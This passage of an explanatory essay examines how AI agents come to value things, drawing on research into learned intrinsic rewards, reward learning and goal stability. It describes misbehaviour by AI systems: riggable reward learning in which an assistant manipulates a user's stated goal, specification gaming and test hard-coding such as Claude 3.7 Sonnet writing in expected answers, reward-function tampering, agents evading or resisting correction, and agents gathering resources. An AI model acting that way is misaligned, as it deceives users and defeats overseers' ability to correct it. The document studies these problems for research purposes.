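of the accuracy above chance. They kept 99% for the lists and 98% for the names. The weights favour theorems whose proofs are deep, draw on several subfields and are long compared with the statement. Surprisingly, giving algebra or probability its own weights didn't improve the predictions. In a separate set of papers, individual authors did have stable preferences of their own, but these were small compared with what everyone shared.

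So a mathematician probably shares most of her taste in theorems with her colleagues. She could have acquired it because they praised her for the right kind of result or because she imitated them, and Gangloff's data don't show which. The data also record only which results people single out. Gangloff assumes that people are more likely to single out results they find more interesting, but a theorem may also have a name because somebody famous proved it.

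The language model in the table, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rated how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem. When Gangloff also gave it the proofs, it did about as well as the features on main results and named theorems, and better on the lists. He attributes its advantage on the lists to its knowledge of the *canon*, the results that people teach and survey. So its ratings draw on earlier human judgements, even when no person takes part.

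A rating that predicts people's choices can still be a bad reward. An agent rewarded more for longer proofs of shorter statements could fill a library with facts such as "this 300-digit number is prime", some of which would take enormous calculations to prove. Gangloff notes that each of the usual measures has obvious counterexamples when used alone. Combining features makes such tricks harder, but an agent searching for high scores will consider statements unlike those mathematicians have had to choose between.

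### A learned sense of interest

In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) had a system learn its own measure of interestingness. They built FERMAT, an environment in which a program develops a mathematical theory step by step. FERMAT has nine rules for making new definitions and four for making conjectures, which an automatic prover then tries to prove or disprove. For example, one rule turns "$x$ times $z$ equals $y$" into "there is some $z$ for which $x$ times $z$ equals $y$", meaning that $x$ divides $y$. Further steps can lead to the definition of a prime. Most combinations of rules lead to something trivial or dull, so the program needs a way to choose which concepts to develop.

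An *interestingness measure* is a short piece of code that scores each concept in the context of the theory so far. Tsoukalas and colleagues have a language model write many such measures. They run each one in FERMAT, keep the most successful and have the language model write variations on them. Occasionally, a language model picks out useful subroutines from the best measures and stores them for reuse, as in library learning. The resulting measures did significantly better than hand-written ones at discovering concepts in elementary number theory and finite fields.

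A measure is successful here if it leads the program to a high total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Before the search starts, the researchers fix a list of well-known concepts, and the program gets a reward of 1 when it creates one of them and 0 for anything else. Suppose each step multiplies the value of a reward by $\gamma=0.9$, and one measure leads to listed concepts after two and five steps, while another does so after four and nine. The first scores $0.9^2+0.9^5\approx 1.40$ and the second $0.9^4+0.9^9\approx 1.04$, so the first is more likely to survive. A concept that isn't on the list adds nothing to a measure's score, even if it is brilliant.

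The measure is therefore roughly like a value function, and the list is like a fixed reward function. The measure can give a high score to a concept its designers never thought of, but the search keeps the measure only because such scores have led to listed concepts.

This would change if the researchers stopped tuning the measure and used it to guide a search in a field for which they had no list. The program would then use the measure's scores to choose what to pursue, and nothing would correct them. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent was in this position after its caregiver left. The measure might well be useless in the new field, but the program would still go by it.

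### Knowledge as something to rearrange

Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, want agents to care less about external reward and more about the state of their own knowledge. Their proposed agent has two parts. An *executor* solves the task at hand, and a *curator* decides what to store, combine or discard in a library $Z$. The curator's reward is *representational empowerment*,

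$$\mathrm{RepEmp}(Z)=\max_{\omega}I(Z';\omega\mid Z),$$

where $\omega$ is a sequence of changes to the library and $Z'$ is the library that results. This is ordinary empowerment with the agent's knowledge in place of the outside world. Suppose a mathematician could revise her methods in eight ways, with eight different and predictable results. Her library would have 3 bits of empowerment.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that learns to play melodies. It replaces two programs, one for moving up in pitch and one for moving down, with a single program that takes the direction as an input. It can also combine a program for arpeggios with one for repetition. The formula discourages relying on one huge program that could generate any melody, because small changes to it would have unpredictable effects, which lower empowerment.

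Compression rates a lemma by the proofs the system has already written, while this formula measures what the system could still build from its library. The formula seems closer to why a mathematician values a flexible technique before she has found a second use for it. It doesn't explain as well why she is attached to a finished theorem she doesn't want to modify.

External reward also plays a larger part than the proposal's title suggests. The executor still maximises it, and a new program normally has to prove useful in some task before the curator considers it for the library. The curator maximises a fixed formula, which, like ordinary empowerment, counts trivial outcomes. A switch with 1,024 settings that only renamed a library's variables would add 10 bits, unless someone had already decided not to count renamed libraries as different.

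### Whose standard is it?

If OpenAI trained its model even partly on checked proofs, a reward that made no reference to the new theorems helped produce them. The reduction thesis predicts this, since knowledge can grow without limit while the reward stays fixed. The standard for which theorems are worth proving is a separate matter. In these cases it came from people, a fixed formula, or a measure that the system learned.

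When Bloom chooses the problems, he sets the standard, and a model that solves them needn't share it. Compression and representational empowerment assign value to new things by an existing standard. A learned measure is the best candidate for a new source of value, and it could count as a new reward once nothing in the learning process corrected it. FERMAT's measure doesn't meet this condition while the researchers keep tuning it to their list, but it would if they froze it. Gangloff's weights would also meet it if an agent used them to guide its exploration and nobody updated them, although what they favour would still come from human choices.

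One could object that a frozen measure is just an out-of-date guess about a list, but a mathematician's taste may likewise be an out-of-date guess about what will win praise. The difference is that she can learn that the praise has stopped and ask herself whether the theorem still matters, while a frozen measure has no mechanism for detecting that its list is gone.

A system that revised its own measure because of what it had discovered would be a more convincing new source of value. For example, it might find that a concept it had rated as dull explained a dozen results it had rated highly, and rate that kind of concept higher from then on. It would need some standard for revising the measure, so the regress would return, but that standard could be much looser than a list of concepts. FERMAT's measures change only in response to the list. If OpenAI's model did pose some of its own questions,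 it would be worth finding out how it chose them and whether its choices changed as it proved more theorems.

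## Choosing, learning and changing an AI's reward function

Tsoukalas and colleagues judged their program against a list of known concepts but had it search using a learned measure of interest. An agent's designer can likewise give it a reward function that differs from her own measure of success. She can also have the agent learn its reward function from people, or let the function change while the agent is running. How learned value works partly determines what the agent ends up pursuing.

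### A reward that differs from the designer's goal

In "Where Do Rewards Come From?" (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto posed the *optimal reward problem*. A designer has a measure of how well an agent does over its lifetime, and she wants the reward function that makes the agent do best by that measure. If the agent has little foresight or little time to learn, it may do better by her measure when it is rewarded for something other than exactly what she measures.

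Suppose a designer wants a program to prove as many theorems as possible in ten months. An old method yields one theorem a month. A new method yields nothing in the first month, while the program learns it, and three a month after that. The program looks only one month ahead. If its reward is 1 per theorem, it compares 1 with 0, sticks to the old method and proves 10 theorems. If the designer adds a reward of 2 for learning a new method, the program compares 1 with 2, switches, and proves $9\times 3=27$ theorems. A program that could plan ten months ahead would have switched without the extra reward.

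The designer wanted new methods only as a means, but the program's reward function now includes them as an end, much as people's includes sugar. The optimal reward problem therefore gives a good reason for a fixed core to contain things like curiosity, but it doesn't settle whether the core has to stay fixed.

### Learning a reward over many lifetimes

Singh, Lewis and Barto searched exhaustively through possible reward functions, which limited them to simple results such as a preference for certain objects, according to Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*. Zheng and colleagues replaced the search with two nested learning loops. In the inner loop, an agent begins with random behaviour and learns from an intrinsic reward alone. It makes many attempts at a task, and together these form one lifetime. The outer loop adjusts the parameters $\eta$ of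 the intrinsic reward function to increase

$$J(\eta)=E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_{t+1}\right],$$

where the $r$'s are the task's own rewards over a lifetime of $T$ steps. The average is over different tasks and newly created agents. Only the reward function passes from one lifetime to the next, much as innate drives pass from parent to child while knowledge of number theory doesn't.

The outer loop calculates how a small change in $\eta$ would alter what the agent learns, and so how well it would perform later. Following this effect through thousands of learning steps takes too much computation, so Zheng and colleagues follow it through a limited number of steps and train a second network to estimate the task reward over the rest of the agent's lifetime.

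They tested the method on four small grid worlds. In the first, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in one place for a lifetime of 200 attempts. The learned reward encouraged it to visit new squares until it found the goal, and then to keep returning there. Two hand-designed curiosity rewards went on encouraging exploration after the agent had found the goal.

In the second world, the values of objects A, B and C changed between lifetimes. A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward discouraged the agent from touching B, led it to try A and C once each, and then favoured the better one. In another version, A and C swapped values every 250 attempts. A few attempts before each swap, the learned reward began to penalise the agent's current favourite, which made its behaviour more varied and helped it adapt.

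The remaining world had a key that was worth nothing in itself but opened three boxes. Agents that learned from the task's own rewards never opened a box, while agents with the learned reward explored almost as well as possible. The outer loop had presumably made the key rewarding. If so, the key was an end in Rigoli's sense for each new agent, although it entered the reward function only because keys had led to boxes. An agent might keep collecting keys even if the boxes were unlocked, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test this.

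The reward network is small enough for a machine to store, and it is fixed once the outer loop has finished. It still rewards different things at different points in a lifetime, because it takes the agent's whole history as input.

A learned reward also remained useful when Zheng and colleagues reversed the agent's controls, added diagonal moves or used a different learning algorithm. Two methods that passed on behaviour instead of a reward did poorly with reversed controls. In the original worlds, one of them did better than the learned reward because its agents already knew how to get around. The experiments show that a reward function can store knowledge about what to pursue. But the researchers supplied the measure of success, and the agents could not change it.

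### When the agent can influence what it learns to want

An agent that learns its reward function from people during its only lifetime may be able to affect what they teach it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents that learn a reward function and try to maximise it at the same time. Their learning process $\rho$ gives each possible reward function $R$ a probability after each complete history $h$. The value of a policy $\pi$, which is a way of choosing actions, is

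$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R(h).$$

The agent thus judges every possible history by the reward function it will have learned by the end of that history. The process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the average reward function it should expect to learn,

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R.$$

In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as her goal. Wanting to be a banker and becoming one would give her a reward of 10, while wanting to be a doctor and becoming one would give her a reward of 1. She knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", so she asks her mother because that leads to the larger reward. Since she already knew both answers, she has chosen what to want without learning anything.

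Now suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career the child ends up wanting. Asking her is still worth $10-1=9$, so the child still does it. Yet the child would have done better to ask her father, by both the banker's reward function (10 against 9) and the doctor's (1 against 0). Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to this kind of certain loss if someone suitably relabels its reward functions, while an unriggable process never does.

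Rigging can also be partial. Suppose a mathematician's AI assistant doesn't know whether she wants theorems or routine sums, and will adopt whichever goal she names. It could earn a reward of 1 from theorems or 10 from sums. If it asks a neutral question, there is a 0.9 chance that she will say theorems, so its expected reward is $0.9\times 1+0.1\times 10=1.9$. If it first reminds her how often proofs fail, that chance falls to 0.5 and its expected reward rises to 5.5. The assistant would give the reminder even if doing so reduced its reward by 3.

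Keeping the average reward function fixed isn't enough to prevent manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that tosses a coin to decide which colour it plays. Normally it is rewarded if that side wins, but before the toss it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a White win, so the learning process is unriggable. But the program will choose the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

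They therefore define a stricter condition. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends on facts about the environment and not on anything the agent does. For example, if the child's parents always agree, asking either one only reveals which career is right. De Font-Reaulx's agent is in a similar position if its basic value is a fact it can't alter. The same isn't true of the student who would come to enjoy either mathematics or law, depending on which she thinks suits her.

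Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable with a counterfactual. A designer could tell the agent to maximise the reward she would have written down if she had never turned the agent on. The agent could still write down a reward itself, but doing so would give it no evidence about what she would have written.

In a simulated version of the career example, both parents would say "doctor", but the ordinary agent learned not to ask them. Without asking, it gave each career a probability of one half and expected a reward of 4.9 for going straight for the banker's money. Under the reward function it would have learned by asking, this was worth −0.1. The counterfactual agent went for the doctor's stethoscope and received a reward of 0.9.

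A drawback of this solution is that the designer has to settle a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. Even "what my mother would have said" requires a definition of "mother" that the agent can't reinterpret.

The trouble comes from judging plans by the reward function the agent will have later. This is also why an agent that maximised a fixed function of its whole history would take up pebble sorting. An agent that judged plans by its present reward function would not be tempted to do this, but it might resist any correction, even a sensible one.

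### Rewards taken from the world

David Silver and Richard Sutton's "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) predicts that AI agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by acting in the world and learning from the results. Their rewards would come from measurable quantities such as profit, exam results, energy use or heart rate. Silver and Sutton think that maximising just one such quantity might be enough to produce broad intelligence, a view close to that of "Reward is enough". They accept that it wouldn't produce an assistant that users could direct towards any goal they chose.

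For that, they propose an adaptive reward function, a neural network that would take in the agent's interactions with its user and environment and output a single number. The number might depend on a user's heart rate, sleep and steps if she asked to get fitter, or on her exam results if she wanted to learn Spanish. The network would then adjust how it combined these signals based on how satisfied she said she was. This design has the same two levels as the learned rewards in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, which Silver also worked on, but with a person's feedback at the top instead of a score. On DeepMind's podcast, Silver suggested that such a system might be safer than one with a rigid goal, because if it began to cover the world in paperclips, people's distress would lead it to change its combination of signals.

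Letting the network adjust the weights on a hundred signals helps only if some available combination is safe. A powerful agent rewarded for heart rate and steps could force its user to exercise, and one rewarded for exam results could tamper with the marks. Adding a penalty for signs of distress would give the agent a reason to stop the user from showing any. If every combination has such a flaw, adjusting the weights just replaces one bad reward function with another. The agent can also influence the user's satisfaction, so the proposal is almost certainly riggable by Armstrong and colleagues' definition.

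Engineers already deal with many such flaws by watching what an agent does and correcting the reward or the environment. This works well as long as they can spot the problem and switch the agent off. An agent that can plan around people's reactions might behave well until they can no longer correct it. Silver's reply about paperclips assumes that people's distress will affect the reward function soon enough and that the agent won't interfere with that process.

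A more basic difficulty is that nobody has shown how to write a reward function that would make a highly capable agent care about people. A penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, since the designer can apply it only to lies she detects. Humans seem to have innate rewards that help them become kind, but neuroscientists don't yet understand how these work in enough detail for anyone to copy them.

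The reduction thesis makes this worry much stronger. If every learned value serves a fixed reward that includes no concern for others, an agent can understand people perfectly and still treat them as a means. For example, it could watch a queue and learn that waiting leads to ice cream without coming to care whether anyone pushes in.

There is more hope if learned means can become ends, since an agent rewarded for helping people might go on helping them after the rewards stop, as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent did. But such an agent might also keep pursuing an end that its trainers rewarded by mistake.

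Some researchers have called for a separate field of *reward function design*. Reinforcement-learning textbooks cover how to maximise a reward in detail but include very little on what the reward should be, although changing its sign would turn an expert at winning Othello into an expert at losing. Researchers in the new field would study the brain's innate rewards and invent new ones for machines. Sceptics doubt that any single number would remain safe under heavy optimisation, and want equal attention given to training data, the environment and constraints on the agent.

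Research on reward functions is most clearly justified for agents that learn almost everything from reward. But language models first learn to continue text that people wrote, and much of their behaviour comes from this training rather than from any reward.

### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

Also, an agent trained on a flawed reward might not try to maximise it. In 2022, Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target of trained agents, a claim that *Two notions of a goal* discusses. He was referring to *policy-gradient* methods, which make an agent's actions more or less likely depending on the reward that follows them.

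Suppose a robot is equally likely to pick up a piece of litter or leave it. A number $\theta$ sets the probability of picking it up, $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and starts at 0. The robot picks up the litter, and a person presses a button that delivers a reward $G$ of 1. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 1, the update is

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,G\,(1-p)=1\times 1\times 0.5=0.5,$$

which raises $p$ to about 0.62. The reward enters only into the update. The next time the robot sees litter, it needs no estimate of reward and no thought of the button to decide what to do.

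If the robot later finds out about the button, it may have no reason to press it. Training has strengthened whatever led it to pick up litter, which could include something like caring about a clean floor. A robot that cared about this and understood its own training would see that pressing the button would leave the litter on the floor and train it to press buttons. It could refuse for much the same reason that many mathematicians would refuse the drug that feels like a proof.

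Training favours agents that want anything that always accompanies reward as much as it favours agents that want reward itself. This is a reply to the objection that training should eventually produce agents that want reward, because it favours agents that get a lot of it. If the robot's training room contains only red litter, rewarding the robot for picking up litter also rewards it for picking up red things. In a new building, it might ignore a grey newspaper and carry off somebody's red scarf.

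This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent learns a goal that fits the reward during training, then competently pursues it in a new situation where the goal no longer fits. In *specification gaming*, by contrast, the agent earns a high reward in a way its designer didn't intend. For example, a program for a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Its reward function favoured the wrong behaviour, whereas the litter robot's was fine for its training room.

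*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the *target states* that an agent tries to bring about from the *success metrics* by which it learns. It notes that people are born with very few target states and learn most of them from feedback during their lives. For a cleaning robot, the success metric can be a reward while the target state is a clean floor. Researchers who say that agents maximise reward often mean the learning algorithm rather than the trained agent, so part of the disagreement is about wording.

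Whether language models aim at reward is an empirical question. Some people took the models' behaviour in 2025 as proof that they do. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, sometimes passed tests of its code by writing in the expected answers instead of a working program. This is specification gaming, but a model that aims to pass tests, look competent or finish quickly could do it too. Reasoning that includes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" is also hard to interpret. The model may aim at reward for its own sake, aim at it as a means to something else, or be repeating how people write about AI.

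A model's attempts to change its own reward function would be better evidence that it wants reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic trained a Claude model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities for specification gaming, then gave it a chance to edit its reward function. The model made the edit in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. This counts against a strong and general desire for reward, though a model that wanted reward might not think of tampering or might expect someone to notice.

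A more direct test would offer a model many choices between completing a task without reward and getting the reward without completing the task. If the model usually took the reward, and nobody had trained or told it to, that would be strong evidence against Turner's claim.

Language models also weaken one argument for that claim. A child comes to love puzzles long before she hears about dopamine, so early training can't strengthen her thoughts about her reward system. A language model, by contrast, learns about reward from text before its reward training begins, so if it happens to think about reward while doing well, training can strengthen that thought along with the others.

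### Why should an advanced AI keep its goals?

Many arguments about dangerous AI assume an agent with one final goal that never changes. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the writer nostalgebraist calls this a "wrapper" structure. The agent may be excellent at chess, planning or proving theorems, but an outer process aimed at the fixed goal controls when it uses each ability. Nothing the agent learns while using those abilities can change the goal.

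People don't seem to work this way. Every mathematician who loves number theory first had to learn that it existed. Some parents discover a kind of value in their children that they couldn't have imagined before having them, and some people have children partly because they hope to change in this way. Humans became far more capable than other apes without the wrapper, so nostalgebraist asks why a capable AI should have it. The answer matters because an AI without a wrapper might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion, as people are.

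A defender of the reduction thesis can say that people's needs, such as food and warmth, are something like a wrapper, since they change much less than people's ideals do. But people also go on hunger strike and die for causes, so these needs don't always override their other motives, as a wrapper would have to.

One reply to *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* is that changing goals tend to become stable as an agent grows more powerful. Its example of an agent with changing goals is Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Alice wants to chain up the werewolf, which wants to get rid of the chains. Since each wastes effort undoing the other's work, both might prefer to become a single agent with compromise goals. This is persuasive for goals that conflict and keep returning, but it fits the parent less well, because she may welcome her new values and have no wish to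 go back.

Another reply imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he judges the pill by his current values. An agent maximising a fixed utility function would refuse any change of goal for the same reason. But nostalgebraist had already granted this argument, which explains why an agent with a wrapper would keep it but not how training would produce one. An agent may even have a reason to change its own goals. If others can partly see what it wants, wanting to keep its promises could make it a more attractive partner.

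The person who gave the Gandhi example suggests instead building an agent that is unsure what it should value and learns this from people. Suppose such an agent is 95% sure that fetching someone a coffee is worth 1, but sees a 5% chance that it has misunderstood people so badly that the result would be worth $-10^{25}$. The expected value is about $-5\times 10^{23}$, so it leaves the coffee alone and looks for a safe way to find out more. Such an agent would welcome correction, but if its learning process is riggable, it would also have a reason to influence the people who correct it.

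A third respondent doubts that learning systems have discrete goals and thinks they have a spread of values that depends on the situation and changes with experience. When existing values give poor guidance in a new area, the agent looks for a new value that helps there and conflicts as little as possible with the old ones. Someone who believes in being kind and not stealing might adopt utilitarianism to choose between charities, then limit it when following it would seem to mean stealing. A mathematician entering a new field could similarly form new standards for its theorems. This is a plausible answer to the regress of standards, since the agent uses its old values to choose new ones, but it doesn't explain where the earliest values came from.

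Another respondent warns that an AI wouldn't be safe just because its goals changed. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so an agent might keep gathering them while its other aims changed. A later commenter thinks that any pull towards a single fixed goal is tiny compared with the influence of the data an AI learns from. If so, an AI's aims could be stable simply because its training has stopped.

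### What happens when the approval stops

Suppose a company trains an AI to prove theorems by giving it approval for each good proof, and then permanently withdraws the approval. If the AI has stopped learning, its stored values can't decay, so every view of learned value predicts that it will carry on much as before. If it keeps learning, the views make different predictions.

| View of learned value | The AI's interest in theorems | What would change its aims |
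|---|---|---|
| Reduction thesis | Fades as its predictions of reward fall | A change in what leads to the core reward |
| Learned means can become ends | Lasts if later rewards can't correct it | Whatever can still alter its acquired ends |
| Goal-based view | Lasts while proving theorems is its goal | Adopting a different goal |
| Empowerment | Lasts while theorems widen what it can do | A change in its options |
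| Evidentialism | Depends on why it thinks the approval stopped | New evidence about what is valuable |

An AI's aims can therefore change even if its reward function stays fixed. On the reduction thesis, its final aim stays the same, but everything it values as a means can change whenever the world does. An AI that valued honesty only as a means might stop being honest if the company training it stopped rewarding honesty. If learned means can become lasting ends, honesty is more likely to survive, but so are mistakes from early training. An evidentialist AI should accept correction from people it regards as a good source of evidence, but might ignore them if it decided they weren't.

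Researchers could test these predictions more cleanly on an AI than on a mathematician. They could make many copies of a trained model, stop giving them approval, and tell half that the approval had stopped only because the company had run out of money. Evidentialism predicts that the interest would last longer in the copies that were told the reason, as with the mathematician whose admirers have retired.
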